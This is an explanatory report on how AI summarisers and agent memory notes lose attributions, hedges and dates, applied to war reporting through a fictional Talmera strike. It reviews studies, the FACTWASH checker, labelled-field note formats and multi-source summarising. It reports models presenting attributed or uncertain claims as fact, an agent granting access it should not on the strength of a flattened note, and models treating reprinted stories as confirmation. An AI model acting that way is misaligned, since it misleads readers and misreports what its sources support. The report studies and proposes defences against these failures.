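Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, published two papers in August 2026 on how such words disappear from the notes that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) store for later use. Neither paper is about news, but storing a note also means shortening a text. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory software stores that Alice became an administrator on 3 August 2026, and the agent later grants her access she should not have.

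### Why attributions and hedges disappear

Developers tune memory software to use few words, respond quickly and find the right note. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) points out that all these goals reward dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, attributions and dates.

The same incentive exists in news. Suppose a developer grades summaries of the Talmera report by asking "How many people died?" Both "40 people died" and "The health ministry said 40 people died" answer the question, but the first is four words shorter. Any reward for brevity favours it unless the developer also asks who gave the figure.

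Common quality scores don't show whether a summary keeps the original level of certainty. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three language models on summarising hospital notes for the next doctor. Their summaries scored about 82 per cent in every condition on BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. But when a summary mentioned a diagnosis, it kept the original level of certainty only 43 to 46 per cent of the time. In another 38 to 42 per cent of cases, it made the diagnosis definite, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia".

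These rates are approximate. A program extracted the diagnoses by matching word patterns, and reviewers found 82 per cent of a sample correct. Doctors had plainly ruled out more than a third of the diagnoses, and dropping "no evidence of" from one of those reverses the diagnosis instead of overstating it.

Du and colleagues also found over-hedging in only about 2 per cent of cases, but their test could hardly have detected more because it left out diagnoses that doctors had stated as definitely present. A model that wrote "possible pneumonia" for a confirmed case would not have lost a point.

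The closest evidence from journalism is *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM. The models were given up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, then asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of 40 answers contained something the documents did not support. The models seldom invented names or numbers. More often they turned an attributed opinion into a plain statement, for example by presenting a senator's view from a hearing as an uncontested fact about TikTok's dangers. Some answers kept a hedge but dropped its source, using phrases such as "is seen as" that don't tell readers who holds the view.

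One person marked all 40 answers, which covered a single topic, so the study identifies a kind of error but doesn't reliably measure how often it occurs. The same error in war news would present an army's justification for a strike as background information.

Shortening a text may remove some kinds of hedges more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine, reports that summaries contained fewer hedges overall than the transcripts, with fewer conversational hedges but more formal ones. If the same happens with war reports, a summary could drop the doubt from a witness's "I think it came from the north, maybe" but keep a ministry's "preliminary assessment", making the witness sound more certain than the ministry.

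### Shortening is not the only cause

People can shorten a text without overstating it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles. Summaries written by people for a medical digest were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of such conclusions were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries.

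Models also remove doubt when they rewrite text without shortening it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or in the style of a New York Times journalist. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. The news-style rewrites changed the certainty in 44 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Across both kinds of rewrite, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

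Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain. But several models made claims sound more certain in about half of their news rewrites even when these were within one word of the original length. They did this by changing the verbs and the opening, for instance by writing that scientists had "discovered" something.

Human-written news about the same findings changed the level of certainty in 24 per cent of cases by the same measure. The comparison isn't fair, because the journalists had other information and other aims. The measure is also rough, since human annotators agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25).

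Telling the models to preserve certainty helped, but not enough. With that instruction and two others, the share of news rewrites with a changed level of certainty fell from 64 to 42 per cent on average. The remaining errors were split about equally between too certain and too doubtful, so a developer who measured only the average change in certainty would see almost none and might think the problem was solved. In Du and colleagues' test, a similar instruction raised the share of diagnoses with the right level of certainty to between 56 and 63 per cent.

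Repeated rewriting can make the loss worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports, 20 per cent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 per cent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. War news may pass from a ministry to a news agency, then to a newspaper and then to an assistant, but Belem and colleagues did not test such a chain.

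### Finding a lost source with word lists

FACTWASH, the free program that gives Kwon's first paper its name, compares a stored note with the text it came from. For each sentence in the note, it finds the source sentence with the greatest overlap in content words. It then runs seven checks, including whether the note has lost a "not", an "if", a hedge, an attribution or a date. If nothing in the source matches, the program reports the sentence as uncheckable instead of passing it.

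The checks for hedges and attributions rely on lists of expressions. Kwon tested these lists on 105,596 sentences that other researchers had annotated for other purposes. The attribution sentences came from PolNeAR, the corpus of political news. Precision is the share of the program's detections that were right, and recall is the share of annotated cases it found.

| Expression | Precision | Recall | F1 |
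|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attributions | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

English has a small, stable set of explicit ways to say "not", so a list can nearly cover them. After Kwon added three terms, recall for negation rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and no further candidate met the rule for inclusion. The same procedure raised recall for attributions only from 0.42 to 0.49. Writers can always attribute a claim in a new way, such as "by the army's count" or "in the ministry's telling".

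Lengthening the word list made the program look better than it was. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions, then added forty terms to catch them, and recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 per cent. On a second set written afterwards, recall was 14 per cent. Three rounds of additions from outside texts raised it to 29 per cent, or two more cases out of fourteen. One was "sources say", which the program had missed because its list contained "said" and "says" but not "say", the form that ended the al-Ahli headlines ("Palestinian Officials Say").

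A language model can find some of the hedges and attributions that the word lists miss. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether the sentence hedged or attributed a claim, and which words did so. The program discarded any answer that quoted words not in the sentence. On 200 sentences from PolNeAR, recall for attributions rose from 0.45 with the word list to 0.60 with the model, and precision hardly changed. For hedges, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

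Kwon's attribution result applies most directly to news because PolNeAR consists of news articles. But even the model missed two in five attributions when reading only single sentences. In FACTWASH as released, the model can only soften or withdraw warnings raised by the word lists, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't catch any more lost attributions. Both methods also check only whether an attribution is present, not whether it names the right source. If a summary attributed the ministry's death toll to the army, a search for words like "said" would miss the error.

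### Word lists against a model judge

Developers could skip the lists, show a model both texts and ask whether the note would mislead someone. Kwon compared the two approaches on 44 notes that real software had written and on 46 examples with deliberately unfamiliar wording. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Notes | Checker | Misleading notes caught | Good notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
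| Real (20 misleading, 24 good) | FACTWASH | 19 | 7 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Adversarial (26 misleading, 20 good) | FACTWASH | 15 | 0 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0 |

The model did very well on conspicuous phrases such as "rumor has it" but missed most of the misleading notes in real output. Its explanations suggest that it checked only whether the claim survived, as when it passed one note because "the memory accurately captures the core fact". The claim usually had survived, even when its source or certainty had not. The same gap made VOA's stronger version of the Human Rights Watch finding look properly sourced.

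The comparison somewhat favours the word lists, because Kwon had chosen the program's matching threshold using notes from the same collection. The model also had to answer a broad question. Asking it whether the note names the same source as the original, with the same degree of doubt, would be a fairer test of its ability to catch this error.

A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty. One is whether a summary keeps the source's attribution of claims to specific people or studies, and four of the other five are about overstatement. None directly covers whether the summary casts doubt on something the source states as fact, so a summary that put "reportedly" in front of every event could score well.

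FACTWASH also does not check for weakened claims, as its reports state. It would probably flag the flattened Talmera summary for losing "said", but it has no check for the over-hedged one, which says a missile "reportedly" hit a market although two reporters saw it happen.

The program's false alarms are a serious problem when it is used on news. Kwon ran it on 4,800 sentences from machine-written news summaries, and it blocked 37.5 per cent of the sentences that three human annotators had all called free of errors. One reason, in Kwon's view, is that a news summary can acceptably leave out "according to the AP", but a stored note should keep it.

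Leaving out the source is fair if the agency's own reporters established the event, but not if the missing words are "according to the army", because the army is a party to the war. A version of the program for conflict news would have to distinguish the outlet that relays a claim from the party that makes it.

How often attributions disappear also depends on the material. Kwon examined the errors in bad notes from two collections. Of the 20 bad notes on conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or something similar. Of the 29 on business emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, only 2 had. Most of the other errors were invented or inferred claims. One note stated that two people worked together in logistics because someone had emailed them both to ask whether logistics could produce a report.

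War reporting contains far more second-hand claims than business email, so one would expect it to behave more like hearsay when shortened, but nobody has measured this. A developer who tested only for lost attributions could miss claims that the model had made up.

### Labels, brackets and full sentences

Finding a lost attribution is useful only if the software can restore it. In an early trial, Kwon asked a model to repair its notes before storing them. The model added the missing doubt back in brackets, such as "(per informal report)", but the next round of shortening removed it. None of the repairs changed the final result.

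Kwon then tested whether the form of the note makes a difference. The proposed format has four labelled fields: CLAIM, SOURCE, CERTAINTY and AS_OF (the date when the claim held). CERTAINTY can be asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified. The grammar of some languages similarly requires speakers to mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English this information is optional, so it is easy to delete.

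For the main experiment, Kwon wrote each of 60 claims as two notes with the same content. One note gave the source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them in labelled fields. In the Talmera case, the bracketed form would be "40 people died (per the health ministry; unverified)". A model received each note with seven unrelated ones and had to shorten all eight to 25 words, or to 12 in a harder version. It did this three times for each note and length. A model that could see only the result then judged whether the claim appeared as established fact, appeared with its doubt or source, or was missing.

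| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source or doubt survived, labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Source or doubt survived, brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Difference in points | +15.8 | +15.3 |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |

Some of the benefit came from keeping claims that would otherwise have disappeared. For a news reader, omitting a claim and stating it as bare fact are different problems, because only the second asserts something nobody has established. In the 25-word test, Haiku stored 28 per cent of the bracketed claims as bare fact, compared with 11 per cent of those in labelled fields.

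Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and published a prediction and a rule for judging it before rerunning the test on Haiku. The difference was +15.6 points, with 38 claims favouring fields and one favouring brackets. An earlier set of ten claims, all about office work, had shown a difference of only 3.7 points on each model, too small to distinguish from zero, so a test of war reporting that used ten claims could be just as misleading.

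Labelled fields differ from brackets in several ways at once, so Kwon also tested the differences separately. The numbers are changes in the share of notes whose source or doubt survived, in percentage points:

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Taking the source and certainty out of brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Wording them as full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
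| Adding length but no information | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Both models did better with labels but not with extra length. Sonnet's fall of 10.3 points may not be real, since a second scoring method that used no model showed a rise. That method also found no benefit from labels, but it couldn't have detected one because it used FACTWASH's word lists and did not recognise entries such as "CERTAINTY: rumor".

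For news, the most useful comparison is between labelled fields and full sentences such as "40 people died. This came from the health ministry. It is unverified." The steps from brackets to full sentences added up to a gain of about 19 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet, close to the gain from labelled fields. Kwon detected no difference between labelled fields and full sentences, but the data are too imprecise to show that they are equally good.

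So the 15-point advantage is over brackets, which journalists rarely use to attribute claims. They write "The health ministry said 40 people died", a form that Kwon did not test. An attribution at the end of a headline, as in the al-Ahli coverage, is closer to a bracketed aside, but it is not the same. Labelled fields might improve on ordinary news prose by 15 points or not at all.

The experiment has other limits. Kwon invented all the claims, wrote them in English, and tested two models, both from Anthropic. Models did nearly all the scoring. Kwon, working alone, checked only 50 notes by hand and agreed with the model on 86 per cent of them.

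The length limits allowed only about three words per note even in the easier version, whereas the good summary of Talmera uses 38 words for a single report. Kwon found only a small effect with looser limits and makes no claim about them. The results are therefore more relevant to one-line notifications, like those that caused trouble for Apple, than to a paragraph from a chatbot.

A simple program can check labelled fields, an advantage that doesn't depend on these percentages. Under Kwon's rules, CERTAINTY can't be "asserted" if the source hedges, SOURCE can't be empty if the text names a speaker, and AS_OF can't be empty if the text gives a date. A news version would also need a rule against over-hedging, so that CERTAINTY can't be "unverified" or "rumor" if reporters state an event on their own authority. These rules wouldn't catch a SOURCE field that names the wrong ministry.

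An assistant could fill in the fields first and then write its summary from them, so readers would still get ordinary prose. In a pilot with ten notes on one model, Kwon found that this order raised the number of faultless results from three to seven. Ten notes are too few to rely on, but the procedure takes little effort, and anyone with a set of war reports could repeat it.

### Why source and certainty need separate fields

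An attribution alone may not make a model cautious. In an earlier paper from June, *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false note about Alice's access rights and had them decide on her requests. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81 per cent of the requests. When it attributed this claim to a user, four of the five granted 79 to 81 per cent. With the hedge "probably", the rate fell to between 0 and 40 per cent.

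The models' decisions had depended mostly on how confident the wording was, not on the source. Deciding who may open a file differs from answering questions about a war. People may also read attributions differently than models do, but assistants increasingly work from notes and summaries written by other models. "The army said it had fired at a rebel command post" names the source correctly, but a model reading it could still take it as fact that the target was a command post. Adding the word "unverified" gives the model a second reason for caution.

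### One field, two sources

On Tuesday, the four fields work well for the Talmera report.

| CLAIM | SOURCE | CERTAINTY | AS_OF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile hit the covered market | Two reporters for the newspaper, who saw it | Asserted | Tuesday |
| 40 people died | Health ministry | Unverified | Tuesday |
| There was a rebel command post beneath the market | Army | Unverified | Tuesday |

Suppose the rebels deny on Wednesday that there was a command post. The SOURCE field for that claim now has to contain something like "the army said there was one, the rebels denied it". A model that has to save words can cut this to "army". That is still the right source for the claim as written, so the note would pass a check for empty fields, but a reader would not learn about the denial.

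Kwon found that labelled fields did better than brackets on both models for six of the seven kinds of claim. For the seventh, claims on which two sources disagreed, fields had a 12-point advantage on Haiku and close to none on Sonnet. In one example, the sales team says the Helsinki office is responsible for a client, while a planning document lists Berlin. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst involved this kind of disagreement.

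There were only seven such claims, and only seven about news, fewer than the ten that had already misled Kwon once, so the exact numbers mean little. The design fault is still clear, because one field can't properly record two speakers who contradict each other, as speakers in a war do every day.

The CERTAINTY field also fails on Wednesday. None of its four permitted values means "disputed", and in the Helsinki example Kwon had to write "contested", which isn't on the list. A longer list would not be enough, because the army is certain there was a command post, the rebels are certain there wasn't, and the newspaper doesn't know. "Asserted" describes both parties' positions and "unverified" describes the newspaper's. FactBank avoids this confusion by labelling the same event separately for each source.

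AS_OF has a similar problem. The missile hit on Tuesday, the denial came on Wednesday, and investigators might reach the site on Friday. A single date isn't enough, because a reader needs to know both when each party spoke and when somebody last checked.

Kwon calls a format with room for several attributions the obvious repair but has not tested one. For the command post it could look like this:

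| Speaker | Position | Evidence offered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | There was a command post | None | Tuesday |
| Rebels | There was no command post | None | Wednesday |
| Newspaper | Could not verify either account | Reporters could not enter the basement | Wednesday |

The evidence column is worth the extra space. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of their sources, recommends that every stored note include its supporting evidence and update history as well as its source, date and confidence. When Ukraine and Russia blamed each other for the Kostiantynivka missile, only Ukraine cited evidence, and a list of speakers alone would not show that difference.

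The three rows also need to stay together. If the software stored the army's statement and the rebels' denial as separate notes, it could drop one when space ran short. In Kwon's 12-word test, the models usually lost the whole claim in either form. Losing only one of the two statements would leave a one-sided account rather than a gap, even though the remaining statement was correctly attributed.

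Twelve well-chosen words are enough for one report: "Missile hits Talmera market; ministry says 40 dead; rebels dispute army's account." The reader learns that there are two accounts, though not what the army's account is.

A format that records disagreement could also make over-hedging worse. If software marked a claim as disputed whenever somebody denied it, any government could keep a finding in doubt by denying it. President Trump's remark about the Minab school would have been enough to mark US responsibility as disputed. The software should record the denial but change the claim's status only when someone produces evidence.

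## Summarizing several reports that disagree

Suppose a reader asks on Friday what happened in Talmera, and the assistant's search returns six articles. Four outlets carry the same news agency story from Tuesday, in which the health ministry says 40 people died. In the fifth article, from Wednesday, the army says there was a command post beneath the market, and the rebels deny it. In the sixth, from Friday, independent investigators who examined the site and the hospital records count 27 dead.

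A note with room for only one source per claim can't record all this, and counting articles gives the wrong answer. Four articles report 40 and one reports 27, but the four all repeat one ministry's claim, which the Friday count has superseded.

### Many outlets, one source

Copying like this is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9 per cent of them with an article from another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches on shared text such as login pages. The real share of copies is probably higher, because many matching articles were not among the 200,000 and the search can't recognise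 rewritten stories.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether copies persuade language models. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, which the models couldn't check against anything they knew, and asked whether each claim was true. These are the shares that the models accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three, with a note that all are reprints of one story |
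|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small open models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero was too low. Three reprints of one story are still one report, so its acceptance should have returned to about 64 per cent. With the note attached, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. An assistant that reacted this way would hedge too much on accurate agency reporting. All four models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

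A simple remedy is to show the model only one report from each group of copies. In a simulated news stream, this cut the share of copied falsehoods that the four models accepted by 10 to 24 points and reduced the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. But the rule keeps the earliest report in each group, so if the agency reissued its Talmera story with a corrected toll and little else changed, the program could discard the correction. For war news, keeping the latest version would be safer.

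Rewritten copies are harder to find. Three language models each reworded 200 articles, and the text-matching program linked none of the rewrites to the originals. A second program looks for new names, numbers and quotations, which independent reporting usually adds. It caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. However, it recognised just 17 per cent of the pairs in which two outlets had worked from the same source. A reporter who adds local detail to a ministry's statement still relies on the ministry for the toll.

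Attributions partly solve this problem. If all four outlets kept "the health ministry said", an assistant can tell without comparing their text that they share a source.

In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) treat agreement between the original article, Wikipedia and the open web as a sign that a claim in a summary is reliable. They cite journalists' practice of corroborating claims with independent sources, but a Wikipedia entry and a dozen web pages may all cite the same ministry. Their system also revises claims that the collected evidence contradicts, which is risky when the summary attributes a claim to someone. Changing 40 to 27 in "The ministry said 40 people died" would misquote the ministry.

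### Reliability against repetition

An assistant might instead give more weight to reliable sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models weigh sources. Each model saw two tables, each from an invented source, that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or event, and had to choose an answer. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

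Repetition overturned that order, and the models responded mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models' preference shifted towards it by 30 percentage points on average, and all 13 now favoured it over the government's. Identical tables from two different users produced a similar shift of 34 points, but a single table with both users' names above it produced a shift of only 6 points.

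Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. The experiment used tables and forced choices, so it shows a tendency but doesn't measure how often a news summary would go wrong.

Restoring the original order may not help in a war, because a government is often one of the parties. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) includes a prompt that lists official government sources first among highly credible ones. That ranking is reasonable for a question about a vaccination schedule, but for the Minab school strike it could favour the US president's doubts over Airwars' list of names. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking of sources suits every context. It is more useful to ask what each source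 was in a position to know, as with the toll and the munition at al-Ahli.

### How much of the differing information reaches the summary

An assistant can also leave out the less common account. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiverseSumm, the first large test for this omission. The researchers built it from stories on Google News, mostly from March 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote questions about each story and extracted every article's answers. The researchers kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of the articles answered it and the answers differed. Another program grouped equivalent answers, and people checked the results. The set has 245 stories, with ten articles each and an average of 2.5 questions per story.

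Human evaluators judged 96 per cent of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries to be faithful, but found that the summaries covered only 37 per cent of the differing answers. So a summary can contain almost nothing false and still omit most of the differences between the outlets' reports. The models tended to draw on the first and last articles they received. They also covered an answer more often when more articles contained it, which favours the ministry's 40 over the investigators' 27.

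In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025), Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues first had models list each article's key points. A statistical method then chose points that differed from one another, and the model wrote its summary from those. Coverage rose from 48 to 59 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 55 to 58 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did the scoring, so these figures aren't comparable with the 37 per cent from human evaluators.

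Different answers in DiverseSumm can be compatible. For example, articles that give different reasons for slowing AI development can all be right. A method that selects for difference also ignores evidence, so it could choose a baseless rumour because no other article contains it.

### Finding the passages before writing

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system called CAMS that ties each claim to its source before it writes anything. It works in five steps:

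1. A language model splits each article into single claims and copies out the words that support each one. Ordinary software finds those words in the article and records their position. If it can't find them, it drops the claim.
2. The system groups equivalent claims from different articles, after a second model confirms that each implies the other. This keeps "30 killed" apart from "47 killed". The system marks pairs that contradict each other.
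3. It selects groups that seem important, have good support in their own passages and don't repeat one another.
4. The language model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends each sentence with the labels of the groups it used.
5. Another model checks that the cited passages support the whole sentence and every separate fact in it. The system attempts up to two repairs, then deletes a sentence that still fails.

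Every sentence therefore links to a specific passage, even when the models perform badly. Guan adds that the passage may not support the sentence, since a model can misread an article or group together claims that differ.

The closest competitor was Attribute First, an earlier system that also selects passages before writing but doesn't merge matching claims across articles. Guan also compared CAMS with a language model that summarized and cited in one step, and with two older summarizers. The first three rows below come from MultiNews, a standard collection of news stories, and the last comes from DiverseSumm.

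| Measure | CAMS | Attribute First | One-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision, scored by a separate model | 84% | 76% | 59% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Average time to check a claim | 9 seconds | 14 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Conflicts between articles that the summary showed | 61% | 22% | 18% |

A summary counted as showing a conflict only if it gave both sides and linked each to an article that asserted it. When several articles supported a claim, CAMS identified 64 per cent of the supporting sources, compared with 38 per cent for Attribute First. CAMS cost about eight times as much to run as the one-step model.

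Writing first and adding citations afterwards lowered precision only from 84 to 79 per cent, so the order of the steps explains little of CAMS's accuracy. But 11 per cent of that version's sentences had no citation.

One of Guan's examples concerns a drug recall. In one article, "the company said the impurity came from a third-party solvent supplier". Another article reported that investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration had traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. The one-step model wrote of "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", which presented the company's claim as fact and left out the investigators' finding. CAMS marked the two accounts as contradictory.

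CAMS still has weaknesses that matter for war news. In a separate test, its contradiction detector missed about a third of real contradictions. It also scores a claim as more important when more articles contain it, so four reprints would make the ministry's toll look more important than it is.

### Citation and attribution

Computer scientists often use "attribution" to mean a link between a sentence and a document. The usual standard, "attributable to identified sources", comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Annotators first work out what a sentence means in context, for instance whom "he" refers to. They then ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the sentence, interpreted as of a given time.

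If the flattened sentence "40 people died" cites the first Talmera report, a careful reader would reject "According to the newspaper, 40 people died", because the newspaper reported only that the ministry said so. A less careful reader might accept it, since people use "according to" loosely for anything they read in an article. Annotators need an explicit instruction to read the phrase strictly, or the test will pass flattened claims.

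A *citation* identifies the page where the assistant found a sentence. An attribution, in the journalist's sense, tells the reader who made the claim. An answer can have either without the other:

| Answer | Link to the article | Citation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a rebel command post beneath the market. | Yes | Present | Missing |
| The army said there was a rebel command post beneath the market. | No | Missing | Present |
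| The army said there was a rebel command post beneath the market. | Yes | Present | Present |

Like Copilot's answer about NATO, the first answer links to the right article but doesn't attribute the claim to whoever made it. CAMS's final check would catch this error only if the checking model didn't treat an army's statement as proof that the statement is true. Guan gives no separate score for such cases.

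Even the third answer doesn't show that the command post existed. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of a statement and the quality of its source to other tests. Guan likewise writes that attribution guarantees "only" that the provided sources support a statement, and those sources may be unreliable.

### When one account is better supported

False balance means presenting two accounts as equally credible when the evidence favours one. It is a form of over-hedging, and an assistant can produce it even when every citation and attribution is correct. For example, if investigators counted 27 dead after inspecting the site and a ministry estimated 40 on the first day, "Investigators say 27 people died, while the ministry says 40" is accurate but makes the two figures look equally credible.

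Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They sorted 458 questions and their search results into five kinds, which would apply to Talmera as follows:

| Kind | Recommended response | Talmera example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer plainly | A missile hit the market |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers | One article counts the dead, another the injured |
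| Conflicting opinions or findings | Present the debate neutrally | The army and the rebels on the command post |
| Outdated information | Prefer the latest | 40 dead on Tuesday, 27 on Friday |
| Misinformation | Disregard the false source | A post that puts the strike in another town |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to 78 per cent of the questions without a conflict, but to only 36 per cent of those with conflicting opinions. When it was told to identify the kind of disagreement before answering, its score on conflicting opinions rose to 73 per cent, while its score on questions without a conflict fell to 75. Identifying the disagreement and answering in a single step lowered the no-conflict score further, to 71 per cent. Looking for disagreement evidently made the model a little more likely to hedge where there was none. When the researchers supplied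 the correct kind of disagreement, the model scored about 90 per cent on questions without a conflict and 88 per cent on conflicting opinions, so much of the difficulty lies in recognising the kind of disagreement.

Two of the recommended responses need adjusting for war. If the ministry repeats its figure of 40 on Saturday, its report is the latest but not the best supported. A government's false denial still belongs in the summary, as Trump's remark about Minab did.

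Prompts that simply ask for balance achieve little. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a report's claims that some source documents supported and others contradicted. A lower score is meant to show that the report acknowledges disagreement. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and note conflicts lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's score only from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent, and made Qwen3's slightly worse.

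The measure may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that it penalises sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y" because it scores each half as a one-sided claim. The measure also gives every document equal weight, so on Friday "27 people died" would count as a conflicted claim because old copies of agency reports contradict it. A model trained to improve its score would learn to hedge the confirmed toll.

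The prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) instructs a model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally and to reflect disagreement if the question is genuinely contested. This is good advice if "equally" means by the same standard. But a model could also take it to mean that both sides deserve equal weight, so a bare denial would count as much as an inspection.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that three models did not drift towards false balance when users were sceptical about science, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often. But a model can often repeat a published consensus on science, and no such consensus exists for a strike from three days ago.

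A summary of conflict news should call one account better supported when someone has examined evidence that could have counted against it and the other side has offered no comparable evidence. The Minab case met that test by July. The origin of the Kostiantynivka explosion remained disputed because Ukraine cited missile fragments against the New York Times' finding. The evidence should be independent, as well as the articles. At al-Ahli, the Israeli military and the Associated Press had both misread the same footage, so their agreement about it was weak evidence.

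*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to test this judgement. The test would pair the same question with verified updates and with plausible false ones, then count how often a model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. A model would fail if it accepted every update or always stuck to the first report.

A good answer to Friday's question about Talmera could read:

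> A missile hit a market in Talmera on Tuesday and killed 27 people, according to independent investigators who examined the site and hospital records. The health ministry had initially said 40. The army says it fired at a rebel command post beneath the market, which the rebels deny. Neither side has published evidence.

The assistant prefers the investigators' toll and explains why, but doesn't choose between the army and the rebels. It doesn't consider how many outlets carried each figure.

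## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell and train their models to do

To write the Friday answer about Talmera, an assistant has to accept the investigators' count but leave open the question of the command post. Developers write down how they want a model to behave, then train it until it mostly does. OpenAI calls its public description the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution.

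### OpenAI's rules for contested subjects

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: its models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

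Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the values. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant professional norms.

All three apply to a war report. An assistant that writes "the army hit a rebel command post" asserts something it doesn't know and denies readers the chance to decide whether to believe the army. Newsroom rules on attribution are also professional norms. But a model has to work all this out from very general wording, and it might fail to.

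In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), turns such values into rules. In a section on objectivity, OpenAI tells its models to "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". An assistant following this rule could use "punished" only if it attributed the word to the newspaper. This is close to the BBC's principle about other people's language.

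OpenAI also says models should give each view attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support", but it doesn't rank these two criteria, which can conflict. By July 2026, for example, the evidence for US responsibility at Minab was strong, but the US president still did not accept it. When the two conflict in a war, evidence should count for more, because each side's public tends to accept its own army's account.

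Another rule forbids steering users by emphasizing things selectively or leaving out viewpoints. It would cover the Talmera headline that gave the army's explanation but didn't mention the deaths.

OpenAI also says a model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Its example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, is an easy case. In a war, somebody nearly always offers an opposing account, and the hard part is deciding whether it is valid.

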